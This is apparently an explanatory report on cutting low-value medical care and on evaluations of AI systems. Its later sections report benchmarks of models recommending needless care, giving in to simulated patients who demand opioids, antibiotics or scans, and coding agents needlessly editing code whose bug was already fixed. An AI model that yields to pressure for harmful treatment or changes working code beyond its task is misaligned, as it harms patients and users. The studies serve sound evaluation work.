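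One method was a screen suggesting other treatments. Another was a prompt for clinicians to type a reason for prescribing the antibiotic, and their reason then appeared in the patient's record. The third was a monthly email telling clinicians whether they were among the "top performers", those who prescribed the fewest needless antibiotics.

| | Needless prescribing at start | After 18 months | Extra fall compared with control |
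|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points |
| Typed justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points |

Asking clinicians to justify their prescriptions and comparing their prescribing with their peers' clearly reduced unneeded prescribing, but the effect of suggesting alternatives could have been due to chance. Justification and peer comparison both make an unneeded prescription look like a departure from normal practice.

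The control group improved by 11 points without any of the three methods. A clinic that had introduced typed justifications and compared before with after would have credited them with a fall of 18 points, more than twice the true effect. Many of the successes in the uncontrolled studies that Cliff and colleagues reviewed may be exaggerated in the same way.

The benefit of requiring a justification also faded. A year after the trial ended, needless prescribing had risen from 6.1% to 10.2% in practices that had used it, close to the control group's 11.8%, but only from 4.8% to 6.3% in the peer comparison practices. Clinicians may have got used to comparing themselves with the best performers, whereas the request for a reason disappeared from the screen.

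Changing the default on an order form takes even less effort from doctors. Sharma and colleagues (2019) tested this in cancer practices at the University of Pennsylvania, where patients having radiotherapy to relieve symptoms often had unnecessary daily imaging. They set the default to no daily imaging, but doctors could still order it. Practices switched to the new form at different times, in random order. Among about 1,000 patients, 68% had daily imaging under the old form and 32% under the new one. Part of that difference reflected changes already under way, and the researchers attributed about 19 percentage points to the default.

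Defaults suit tests that doctors order routinely. They would probably do little about an operation that a surgeon has already decided to perform.

### Refusing to pay

England's Evidence-Based Interventions programme took a tougher approach. From 2019, the National Health Service stopped routinely funding four procedures, including knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis and surgery for snoring, and restricted 13 others, such as tonsillectomy, to patients who met set criteria. The programme later added many more tests and treatments. Anderson and colleagues (2023) compared the original procedures with others outside the programme and found no evidence that their use fell faster in the programme's first year. Many local health authorities already restricted some of these procedures, so the national rules may have changed less than they appeared to.

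In the United States, *Projected Savings From Reducing Low-Value Services in Medicare* (Kim and Fendrick, 2025) used narrow definitions and estimated spending on 47 low-value services at $4.4 billion a year. Five preventive services that the USPSTF recommends against accounted for $2.6 billion of this. Kim and Fendrick note that the health secretary already has the legal power to stop Medicare paying for them.

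Medicare's WISeR model, which began in January 2026 and is due to last six years, reviews individual cases instead. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* explains that the model covers selected treatments, including knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis and implanted nerve stimulators, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. A doctor can ask for approval in advance or have the claim reviewed after treatment, before Medicare pays. Six technology companies use AI to check cases against existing coverage rules, and a licensed clinician must approve any recommendation not to pay.

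The main objection is to how the companies are paid. According to HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026), Medicare gives them a percentage of the savings from denied claims, although it plans to penalise them for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates. While fee-for-service rewards doctors for doing more, this arrangement lets a company profit from refusing care that a patient needs, unless the penalties are strong enough.

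Critics also doubt that the clinicians are an adequate safeguard, since busy reviewers may simply accept what the software recommends.

Neprash and Barnett measured the first effects of WISeR, a CMS prior authorization pilot, by comparing the six pilot states with the rest of the country before and after its launch. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that between January and June, spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other reviewed services by 19.5%. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that services outside the programme didn't change significantly, which makes WISeR the likely cause. But Neprash says the researchers can't yet tell whether the care patients didn't receive was wasteful or necessary.

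Some of this care may only have been delayed. Records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, show that within three months Medicare had asked at least four of the six companies for information or a plan to correct problems such as slow responses and technical failures. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer who spent ten hours on the road over two trips to get one back injection. In Texas, companies and officials estimated that reviewers approved 62% of requests at the first attempt, according to *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered. The other 38% could include needless treatments, incomplete paperwork and reviewers' mistakes.

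Skin substitutes, used on wounds, accounted for $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion that traditional Medicare spent on the reviewed services in 2024. The average cost per service had risen from about $2,300 to $21,200 in five years. Medicare also cut the price it pays for skin substitutes nationwide in 2026, which could save a great deal of money without reviewing individual cases.

### Cutting one service in a hospital

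Parker, Kastner and colleagues (2022) point out in *Understanding low-value care and associated de-implementation processes* that hospitals have little research to guide them on how to abandon a practice. The trials still suggest a sensible order of work. A hospital might want to cut daily blood tests for patients whose condition isn't changing, which *Implementing a Multifaceted Intervention among Internal Medicine Residents* names as a target on the Swiss hospital list.

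1. Define which tests are needless, and have doctors check the definition against a sample of patient records.
2. Count the tests for several months before changing anything.
3. Ask doctors why they order them. If the order form repeats the test automatically, a lecture on waste won't help much.
4. Change the form so that each repeat test needs a new order. If that isn't enough, ask for a typed reason and show doctors how they compare with the colleagues who order least.
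5. Introduce the change on randomly chosen wards first, and use the others as a control group.
6. Keep counting after the project ends, and track complications and missed diagnoses as well as tests.

If tests drop just as much on the control wards, something other than the new form is responsible. If every doctor types the same reason, they are treating the prompt as a formality. The recorded count can also drop without a real reduction in testing. Kim and Fendrick warn that when Medicare stops paying for head scans after fainting, doctors may record the reason as a fall instead, so a hospital should check whether other diagnoses or tests increase as the targeted test declines. The most worrying result would be an equal drop in testing among patients whose condition is changing, because they need the tests.

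## Checking for undertreatment: the case against the too-much-medicine critique

A programme that cuts needless care can also cut care that patients need. This risk is central to *The Less-Is-More Crusade*, a New England Journal of Medicine essay by the cardiologist Lisa Rosenbaum (2017). She agreed that doctors should reduce unnecessary care, but argued that the less-is-more movement, in its zeal to find waste, had oversimplified the evidence on how much waste there is, what causes it and how to stop it.

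### The argument against restraint

Woloshin and Schwartz (2018), in *Overcoming overuse*, retell Rosenbaum's story of an inexperienced cardiologist who sends every patient with chest pain for angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries through a catheter. His manager tells him to refer fewer. Rosenbaum asks how anyone can know that he won't stop referring patients who need the test. If he refers everybody because he can't tell which patients are in danger, a lower target won't teach him how to identify them.

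Waste is easier to identify across many patients than in one. A doctor may know that 95 of every 100 scans for some symptom are pointless without knowing which 95. In a discussion published by PNHP, an American doctors' organisation, Landon and Halpern similarly argue that the right rate of "low-value" care isn't zero, because almost every treatment could help somebody, and that insurers will struggle to write rules for patients who differ so much.

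Restraint also makes an appealing story, because it promises both to save money and to spare patients. In The Health Care Blog's *NEJM Blasts “Crusade,” Omits that Its Former Editor Launched It*, Michael Millenson reports Rosenbaum's warning that people believe a coherent story whatever the evidence. He traces the famous claim that 30% of American health spending is wasted to Arnold Relman, a former editor of NEJM. Relman's estimate was "at least 15 to 20 percent" in 1985 and at least a third in 1991, and Millenson calls these figures essentially opinions. Millenson was criticising Rosenbaum for leaving Relman out, but the history he gives supports her doubts about the number.

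The harms of undertreatment can be as hard to see as the harms of overtreatment. If an emergency department sends a woman home and she dies a week later, the doctor who saw her may never find out. *Early death after discharge from emergency departments* (Obermeyer and colleagues, 2017) examined Medicare patients sent home without a diagnosis of serious illness. At the 20% of hospitals that admitted the fewest patients, 0.27% of those sent home died within seven days, compared with 0.08% at the 20% that admitted the most. Some of that gap would exist even if admission saved nobody, because a hospital that admits more people sends home fewer who are about to die.

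### The replies

Woloshin and Schwartz, who study overdiagnosis, answer that leaving the cardiologist alone also harms patients, because needless angiography occasionally causes bleeding, a stroke or death. They want him to use decision aids, get feedback from colleagues and talk with patients about their preferences, while someone tracks the unintended consequences. This answers the example well, though they admit that most of these methods are still used inconsistently.

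They are less convincing on the size of the problem. They say that even the lowest published estimate of waste means trillions of dollars. The estimates range from 6% to 47% of American health spending, which was about $3.5 trillion in 2017, so the lowest is roughly $210 billion a year.

The Lown Institute's *Has “Less is More” gone too far?* concedes that "less is more" is too simple, and that many treatments fall in a grey area where the choice should depend on the patient. It denies that the movement dominates medicine, noting that three quarters of doctors had never heard of Choosing Wisely. It responds to Rosenbaum's warning about the "risks of not knowing" by arguing that knowing too much also has risks, such as false alarms and overtreatment. It says the aim is for patients to get all the care they need without unnecessary care.

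The radiologist Saurabh Jha thinks this aim avoids the difficulty. In The Health Care Blog's *Dr. Nuance versus the Crusaders of the Lost Art*, he argues that reducing waste means missing more cases. A doctor who scans fewer people for a blood clot in the lungs will have fewer false alarms but miss more clots. Jha would accept that trade and wants other opponents of waste to admit it exists. To explain why doctors find it so hard to accept, he quotes Rosenbaum, who says that possibility isn't the same as probability, but that with someone's life at stake "the distinction often feels meaningless."

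Whether Jha is right depends on how well doctors choose whom to test. If they already test the people at highest risk first, they must eventually miss someone as they cut back. But if they test many of the wrong people, they could reduce both waste and missed cases by choosing better.

### How much needed care goes missing

*The Quality of Health Care Delivered to Adults in the United States* (2003) contains the best-known measure of underuse. McGlynn and colleagues checked the medical records of 6,712 adults in 12 metropolitan areas against 439 indicators of good care, covering 30 conditions and prevention. Patients received 54.9% of the care that the indicators called for. The study put underuse at 46.3% and overuse at 11.3%.

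These two figures don't show that underuse is four times as harmful. The study counted overuse only when care was both not recommended and potentially harmful, so it left out most pointless blood tests. Some of the care counted as missing may have been advice that a doctor gave but didn't write down. The records are also more than 20 years old.

The Lancet's global Right Care series (2017) treated underuse and overuse as problems that exist side by side. In one of its papers, *Evidence for underuse of effective medical services around the world*, Glasziou and colleagues describe several points at which patients miss out on treatment. Some can't reach a clinic, some reach one that doesn't have the treatment, some see a doctor who doesn't offer it, and others are offered it and don't take it. A campaign against overuse is most likely to increase the number of patients whose doctors don't offer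 the treatment.

High blood pressure is probably the largest example of undertreatment. The World Health Organization's *Global report on hypertension 2025* estimates that 1.4 billion people had it in 2024, and that just over one in five of them had it under control. In the United States, the National Center for Health Statistics (2024) reports that 59% of adults with hypertension knew they had it, 51% took medication and 21% had it under control.

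The American figure is so low partly because it uses the 130/80 threshold. With the older 140/90 threshold, Muntner and colleagues (2020) found that 44% of American patients had controlled blood pressure in 2017–2018, down from 54% four years earlier. But the world figure uses 140/90, and the benefit of treatment is well established for people far above it. Doctors can overtreat healthy people at 134/84 while many people at 170/100 get no treatment.

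### Two errors in one emergency department

Emergency departments overtest patients with chest pain and also miss some who need treatment. *Scoring systems for the triage and assessment of short-term cardiovascular risk* reports that fewer than 10% of American emergency patients with acute chest pain have an acute coronary syndrome, meaning a heart attack or a closely related blockage. Most emergency doctors consider a miss rate below 1% acceptable, so they test a great many patients. They still miss 2% to 4% of cases, and the patients they miss die at nearly twice the rate of those they admit.

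*Explaining variations in test ordering in primary care* points out that whether an individual patient needed a test may become clear only later, or never. Mullainathan and Obermeyer dealt with this uncertainty by judging groups of similar patients instead of individuals.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer used records of 246,265 emergency visits to a leading American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors ordered a stress test or a catheter examination after 2.9% of the visits, and 14.6% of those tests led to a stent or bypass surgery. Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model to predict which tests would lead to treatment, using 16,405 facts the hospital had on record when the patient arrived. They then tried the model on patients whose records they hadn't used to train it.

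Overtesting was the easier error to establish. Among tested patients, 1% of those in the lowest tenth of predicted risk turned out to need treatment, compared with 55% in the highest tenth. Testing cost an average of $89,714 per year of life gained, which looks like fair value, but it cost $1.35 million in the lowest-risk fifth. About 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life gained.

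Undertesting is harder to prove, because a doctor who leaves a high-risk patient untested may have information that the model lacks. The doctors often did have such information. When the researchers added the patients' ECGs to the model, the predicted risk fell for all of the highest-risk untested patients who had an ECG on file. The researchers therefore checked what happened to untested patients over the next 30 days instead of trusting the model.

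Clinical guidelines suggest considering a test when the risk of a major heart event or death within 30 days is above 2%. The risk was 1.1% among all untested patients, but 15.6% in the small group with the highest predicted risk. Among high-risk patients who had neither a test nor an ECG, 4.3% had a heart event or died. Doctors who recognised the danger but thought these patients too frail for treatment should still have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and harmless, so it seems that nobody had suspected a heart problem.

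The same analysis, repeated on Medicare claims, found that 52.6% of tests were wasteful and that the number of patients who should have been tested but weren't was at least 17.9% of the number tested. This second analysis is weaker because claims data don't include ECG results, but it suggests that the problem isn't limited to one hospital.

### Why doctors make both errors

If doctors judged risk correctly but earned money from every test, they would test too many people but miss nobody who needed testing. Payment lowers the level of risk at which doctors order a test, but high-risk patients would be above that level anyway. Overtesting and undertesting can occur together only if doctors also misjudge who is at risk.

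Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked for the misjudgement by building models of varying complexity. The model that best predicted doctors' decisions used 49 variables, compared with 224 in the model that best predicted patients' actual risk. Doctors weighed most of those 49 sensibly but neglected many small clues that mattered together. They also gave too much weight to textbook symptoms. Patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than others with the same predicted risk, so a patient whose heart attack begins with nausea is easier to overlook.

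This answers part of Jha's argument. A doctor who keeps ranking patients the same way does face the trade-off he describes, but better ranking would reduce both errors. In a cautious simulation of ideal testing, the number of tests fell by 47%, and 29% of the remaining tests went to patients whom doctors currently don't test.

### What happens when testing falls

Some triage shifts at the hospital led to more testing than others, and which shift a patient got depended largely on when she arrived, so the researchers had something close to an experiment. On average, patients who arrived during high-testing shifts did no better over the following year, so a manager comparing averages would have concluded that the extra tests were wasteful.

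High-risk patients benefited from more testing, although the average did not show it. Those who arrived during the highest-testing shifts were about a third less likely to die within a year than those who arrived during the lowest-testing shifts, a difference of roughly 2.5 percentage points. Testing rates on low-testing shifts were more than 80% lower for high-risk and low-risk patients alike. On those shifts, 5.8% of the highest-risk patients were tested, compared with 32.3% on high-testing shifts, and 0.4% of the lowest-risk patients were tested, compared with 3.0%.

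The benefit may be smaller than it appears. Dividing the 2.5-point difference in deaths by the 26.5-point difference in testing gives about nine deaths prevented for every 100 extra tests. That is surprisingly many, since only about half of even the most promising tests lead to treatment. Chance, or better care of other kinds on the high-testing shifts, could explain part of the benefit. The finding that low-testing shifts cut useful and useless tests alike doesn't depend on the benefit's size.

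Patients make the same kind of cut when they have to pay. In *What Does a Deductible Do?* (2017), Brot-Goldberg and colleagues studied a large American firm that moved its employees from free care to a plan with a high deductible, the amount patients pay before insurance contributes. Spending fell by 11.8% to 13.8% because employees used less care, not because they looked for cheaper providers. The care they gave up included scans that were probably wasteful and preventive services that were probably worth having.

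*The Health Costs of Cost-Sharing*, by Chandra, Flack and Obermeyer, traced the effect on deaths. In the years studied, people who joined Medicare's drug plan at 65 got the same budget for the rest of the calendar year whichever month they joined, and paid much more for their drugs once they had used it up. Someone born in February therefore had to make the budget last longer than someone born in September. For each $100 less they had per month, people bought fewer drugs and their monthly death rate rose by 13.9%, or 16.4 deaths per 100,000 people. Patients at high risk of a heart attack cut back on statins more than patients at low risk did.

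The paper's first version, from 2021, estimated a considerably larger effect on deaths, so the exact figure is uncertain. But the researchers ran the calculation on 544 comparison groups not subject to the budget rule, and nearly all gave smaller effects.

### Measuring missed care alongside needless care

A programme to reduce care therefore needs to measure both the care it means to cut and the harm that would follow from cutting too much. Rosenbaum's critics should accept this, since Woloshin and Schwartz ask for the same tracking. Thyroid cancer deaths in South Korea after 2015 and metastatic prostate cancer in the United States after screening fell are measures of such harm, though researchers examined them only afterwards.

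Suppose an emergency department sees 8,000 low-risk patients a year, of whom 0.5% have a blocked artery, and 2,000 high-risk patients, of whom 10% do. In total, 240 patients have a blockage. Assume that a test finds every blockage, and that doctors choose whom to test at random within each group. The department halves its testing, either by cutting tests equally in both groups or by testing only high-risk patients.

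| | Before | Both groups cut by half | High-risk patients only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of low-risk patients | 1,600 | 800 | 0 |
| Tests of high-risk patients | 1,200 | 600 | 1,400 |
| All tests | 2,800 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Blockages found | 128 | 64 | 140 |
| Blockages missed | 112 | 176 | 100 |

The equal cut halves the number of tests of low-risk patients but raises the number of missed blockages by 64. If the department counts only low-risk tests, it will judge the cut a success. The share of tests that find a blockage wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it stays at 4.6%. Testing only high-risk patients uses the same number of tests as the equal cut and misses fewer blockages than before the cut.

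A real department can't count missed blockages directly, but it can count patients who went home without a test and then had a heart attack or died within 30 days. It should divide this number by the total who arrived with possible heart trouble, because a cut in testing changes who is in the untested group. It also needs death records and data from other hospitals, since patients who die at home or go elsewhere won't appear in its files.

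These events are rare. If a quarter of missed blockages led to one, the equal cut would raise the yearly count from 28 to 44, and a rise of that size could just about be chance. A department with a tenth of the patients would go from about 3 to 4, too small a change to learn anything from. Small hospitals would have to pool their figures or audit whether high-risk patients are still getting tests. An audit would reveal the damage sooner than waiting for deaths. Medicare could similarly check how patients who didn't get a spinal injection under its WISeR programme are doing six months later.

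## Testing whether language models recommend too much medical care

Many people now ask a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, whether they need a doctor. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a doctor.

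To test whether a model recommends too much care, researchers give it cases where physicians agree that the patient needs nothing, and count the visits, tests and treatments it recommends. They also need cases where the patient does need care, because otherwise a model that sent nobody to a doctor would get a perfect score. Overall accuracy can hide both errors. If 85 of 100 patients need a visit, a model that recommends one for everybody is 85% accurate but wrong about all 15 who don't need one.

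### Five models and ten physicians

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with ten physicians on cases that included Reddit posts asking for medical advice, messages from invented cancer patients, and exam-style descriptions. For each case, the models and physicians answered three yes-or-no questions: should the patient manage at home, should they see a clinician in person, and do they need a test, referral or other medical resource?

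The researchers also rewrote the cases while trying to keep the medical facts the same. They swapped or removed the patient's gender, added emphatic words such as "really", or added hedges such as "maybe". This produced 6,232 versions of 1,954 cases. Three physicians read each of 2,454 versions, and their majority answer to the original wording became the reference answer.

With the original wording, GPT-4o matched the reference 91.7% of the time and individual physicians 90.5%. But most models recommended needless care more often than the physicians did. The paper shows these rates only in a graph, though its accuracy tables allow a rough estimate for visits. If A is accuracy, B is balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity), and v is the share of patients who need a visit, then:

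needless visits = 1 − (2Bv − A) / (2v − 1)

About 85% of the cases had the same correct answer, which for visits was presumably yes. With v = 0.85, the share of patients sent for a visit they didn't need is roughly:

| | Original wording | Gender swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 10% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13% | 31% |
| MedGemma-27B | 35% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 22% | 54% |
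| Llama-3.3-70B | 61% | 74% |

The first column is biased in the physicians' favor because their own votes set the reference. At most one of the three could disagree with the majority, so their rate could not exceed 33%. The second column is a fairer comparison because its reference came from separate readings of the original wording. In that column, all five models did worse than the physicians, although the gap for GPT-4o could be due to chance. Only about 100 of the cases that physicians read needed no visit.

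Changes in tone affected the models more than the physicians. Gourabathina and colleagues looked separately at cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same after rewriting. Averaged over all the gender and tone changes, accuracy on these cases fell by 14.2 percentage points for DeepSeek, 13.0 for Qwen and 3.6 for GPT-4o, and rose by 0.8 for the physicians.

Small changes in wording led models to wrongly recommend too much care in one case and too little in another. No model recommended a test for a patient who had stomach pain after a spicy lunch, but all five did when the patient sounded less certain. Physicians wanted a visit and tests for a cancer patient who had found swallowing painful for a week, but after a similar change in wording, four of the five models recommended neither.

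The physicians may have been less consistent than they appear. According to the paper, none of them saw two versions of the same case, but most of the Reddit and cancer cases had five versions with three readings each. Ten physicians can't provide 15 readings unless some read the same case more than once, so some may have remembered their earlier answers.

All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so their error rates may not apply to today's best models. The reference standard is only the majority opinion of three physicians, and nobody followed the patients to see who had actually needed care.

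### Newer models, and when to ask a question first

Hua and colleagues tested 11 models, including the more recent GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, at 269 points in reconstructed patient conversations. Each point had one correct response: ask for more information, advise self-care or monitoring, recommend a non-urgent visit, or recommend urgent care. The models first received only the patient's words, then the same words with a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. The table gives results for five of the models.

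| | Missed care, no instruction | Missed care, with instruction | Needless care, no instruction | Needless care, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3% | 5.5% | 43.1% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.8% | 4.8% | 34.1% | 48.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.2% | 17.8% | 61.8% | 35.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 23.3% | 9.6% | 44.7% | 68.3% |
| Gemini Pro | 78.8% | 63.7% | 6.5% | 14.6% |

"Needless" is used broadly here. In 74 of the 123 cases behind those percentages, the model should have asked a question first, so recommending a doctor's visit was premature but might have turned out to be right. The other 49 cases called for self-care or monitoring. On average, the models got 55% of those right without the instruction and 45% with it, and their most common mistake was recommending a non-urgent visit.

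The instruction reduced missed care in 10 of the 11 models and increased needless care in 9. With it, GPT-5.5 missed about 26 fewer cases and made 17 more needless recommendations. This is a good trade if missing an illness is much worse than an unnecessary visit, which is also why a low treatment threshold can be right. Gemini Pro, by contrast, missed most of the care that patients needed.

GPT-5.5 also drafted the cases and classified every model's responses, including its own. A public health doctoral student and a medical trainee checked cases that raised doubts, but no panel of physicians set the correct answers. When two people checked 120 of the classifications, one agreed with 95% and the other with 85%.

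ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, also made both errors. Hua and colleagues cite a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which it recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases suitable for home care.

### When the patient insists

*SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models give in to patients who demand care they don't need. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played the patient, and 19 models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, played the doctor. The doctor's instructions included the relevant medical guideline and asked for empathy. The patient kept pressing for ten exchanges, using fear, stories about friends, open challenges, claims that the matter was already settled, or supposed scientific studies. Each model played the doctor in 75 conversations, for a total of 1,425.

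| Request | Model agreed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CT scan for a low-risk headache | 44.0% | 39.6–48.5% |
| Antibiotics for viral sinusitis | 37.9% | 33.7–42.3% |
| Opioids for recent back pain | 27.2% | 23.4–31.3% |

The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's tactics. Mistral Medium 3.1 agreed to every request, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3 Mini agreed to none. The five tactics differed little, with success rates from 35.1% to 39.3%. GPT-5 refused every request for opioids or antibiotics but agreed to 52% of requests for CT scans. Two physicians rated 95 of the conversations and agreed almost perfectly with the automated scoring on whether the model had given in.

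Peng and colleagues suggest that models give too little weight to delayed or diffuse harms. An opioid overdose is immediate and vivid, while a needless scan does harm through radiation and chance findings that may lead to further tests. This explanation fits the order of the three requests, but so does a difference in apparent benefit, since a scan might find the brain tumour the patient fears, while an opioid can only relieve pain. When the patient appealed to fear, models agreed to 50.5% of the scans and 22.1% of the opioid requests, which fits the second explanation at least as well as the first.

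Three requests are too few to separate these explanations, and Peng and colleagues accept that their data can't show what caused the order. The difference between scans and antibiotics is only borderline significant once the analysis allows for repeated conversations with the same model. GPT-5 Mini doesn't fit the pattern, because it agreed to opioids more often (56%) than to scans (52%). A better test would keep the request the same and change only how soon or how visibly harm could appear.

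The study also had no simulated patients who pressed for care they needed. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score, so the two perfect scores aren't enough to show good judgement. No doctors were tested with the same simulated patients, so the results don't show whether models give in more easily than doctors do.

### The price of a diagnosis

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, measured the amount of testing that models order when they investigate a case step by step. It used 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. The model or physician started with a few sentences about the patient, and could then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis. Another model held the full case file and revealed only what they asked for. The researchers counted each visit as $300 and used an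 American health system's prices for the tests.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 in a cost-aware system | 79.9% | About $2,400 |

OpenAI's o3 spent more than twice as much as the physicians, but it made the correct diagnosis about four times as often. It spent about $10,000 per correct diagnosis, compared with about $15,000 for the physicians. Its higher spending is therefore weak evidence that it ordered too many tests.

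The last two rows of the table are better evidence because they compare the same model on the same cases. In the cost-aware system, o3 plays a panel of five doctors. One looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, another objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the panel can cancel a test after seeing its estimated price. The system was slightly more accurate than o3 alone and cost about 70% less, so much of o3's usual testing was probably unnecessary.

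In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain MRI and an EEG, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

The ordinary instructions may have encouraged some of the extra spending. They told the model to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis, and didn't mention cost. Models may also neglect cost more generally. *Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that none of ten older models addressed health economics in its diagnoses and treatment plans, even when prompted to.

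We can learn little about ordinary patients from these results. As Nori and colleagues acknowledge, none of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so they couldn't measure false positives. Persistent testing helps such patients because there is nearly always something to find, but it could start a cascade of care in someone with a tension headache. The comparison also put physicians at a disadvantage, because all 21 were generalists working without colleagues or search engines, and they saw only the 56 newest cases.

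### Choosing fewer services

Some evidence suggests that models can be more selective than physicians. Avnat, Yanko and colleagues (2026), in *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models*, gave seven models a survey that 137 American physicians had answered in 2017. The survey described two middle-aged smokers with obesity and high blood pressure, and asked how likely the doctor would be to discuss each of 12 or 13 preventive services. The doctor had a 40-minute visit in one version and only five minutes for prevention in the other.

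The researchers scored the answers by average life-years gained per service chosen. One model scored higher than the physicians for the first patient's long visit, and four scored higher in each of the other three situations. Models and physicians that chose fewer services tended to score higher.

A higher average benefit per service doesn't necessarily mean a higher total benefit. Suppose three services would add 3, 2 and 1 life-years. Choosing only the best one gives an average of 3 life-years, while choosing all three gives an average of 2 but a total of 6. A short list makes sense when there are only five minutes to discuss it, but may leave out services worth discussing when there are 40.

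The models were also less likely than physicians to recommend lifestyle advice, which could harm patients because such advice can add years of life. In the short visits, 38% of physicians were likely to discuss diet, exercise or weight, compared with 8.8% of the models' answers. This gap could reflect a preference for tests and drugs over advice, or imitation of the typical physician. If 38% of physicians choose a service, most leave it out, so a model that always gives the most common answer will almost never choose it. The models' answers did vary less than the physicians', which is consistent with imitation.

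The survey had only two patients, both at high risk, and every service on the list had official backing. It therefore tests how models set priorities among useful services, but can't show whether they would refrain from recommending care to a healthy person who doesn't need it.

### Training a model to recognise needless scans

One possible remedy is to train models on explicit rules about when a test is worthwhile. Tziakouri and Menolascina (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning*, used the American College of Radiology's criteria, which rate a scan for a given condition as usually appropriate, possibly appropriate or usually not appropriate. They took about 1,800 ratings covering 30 conditions and trained a small model by rewarding correct answers and, in the main version, reasoning that closely matched the experts'.

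The performance measure was macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the three ratings. Each F1 score combines sensitivity with the share of the model's answers giving that rating that were correct. Counting the ratings equally matters because about 64% of them were "usually not appropriate". A model that always gave that answer would be 64% accurate but have a macro F1 of only 26%.

| | Familiar conditions | Four new conditions |
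|---|---|---|
| Small model, rewarded for answer and format only | 33.5% | 31.0% |
| Small model, also given research evidence and rewarded for reasoning | 51.6% | 44.5% |
| Small model trained to copy the ratings | 36.7% | 43.3% |
| Much larger model without this training | 47.0% | 51.7% |

The added evidence and reasoning rewards helped, but on new conditions the larger model did better without special training. Four conditions are too few to settle which approach is better, and even the best-scoring models made many errors.

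The model trained to copy the ratings mostly answered "usually not appropriate". Using it in a clinic would prevent many needless scans but could also deny scans to patients who need them. Tziakouri and Menolascina do not report these two outcomes separately. A hospital could measure both by giving the model to randomly chosen doctors, then comparing their scans and missed diagnoses with those of doctors without it.

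## Testing whether AI agents act when nothing needs doing, and whether training is the cause

A chatbot that recommends a needless scan leaves the decision to the patient, but an AI agent can carry out its decisions itself because it is a language model with access to tools, such as a file system or a database. Most of the evidence on whether agents act too readily comes from coding agents, which repair and maintain software, because researchers can check exactly what an agent changed.

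An AI system can act too readily in several ways. It may act when nothing needs doing, as when a coding agent rewrites code that already works. It may do more than was asked, as when the agent does its job but also deletes files the user never mentioned. It may also answer a question that has no answer, such as how many apples Tom has left when nobody has said how many he started with. Abstention is a decision to make no change or give no answer because none is warranted. A model that abstains from unanswerable questions may still delete files the user never mentioned, so each behaviour needs its own test.

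### Two hundred bugs that no longer existed

Software teams often receive reports of bugs that somebody has already fixed. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, recreated this situation in a test of 200 cases called FixedBench. For each real bug report, they applied the correct fix to the program, then gave the report to an agent as if the bug were still there. The agent could add tests or comments, but any change to the program's working code counted as a needless edit.

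The five models tested made needless edits in 35% to 65% of cases, even though they could run the program and the latest entry in the program's change history was the bug fix. When the researchers removed the history and left the agent to set up the software, needless edits by Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 rose from 35% to 50%. Supplying a test that showed the bug was gone lowered the figure only to 27%.

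The researchers also varied the instructions for Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini:

| Instruction | Needless edits, Sonnet 4.6 | Needless edits, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 43.5% | 63.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 34.5% | 52.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is gone | 19.5% | 11.5% |

An agent told to edit the code is partly obeying when it does so, so giving it only the bug report is the fairer test. Telling agents to reproduce the bug didn't help unless they were also told what to do if the bug was gone.

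More reasoning made little difference. As GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort went from low to extra high, needless edits fell from 38.5% to 34.2%, which could be chance. The table above gives 39.5% for what seems to be the same extra-high setting. That is 5.3 points above the 34.2% measured here, a larger difference than the 4.3-point drop between low and extra high.

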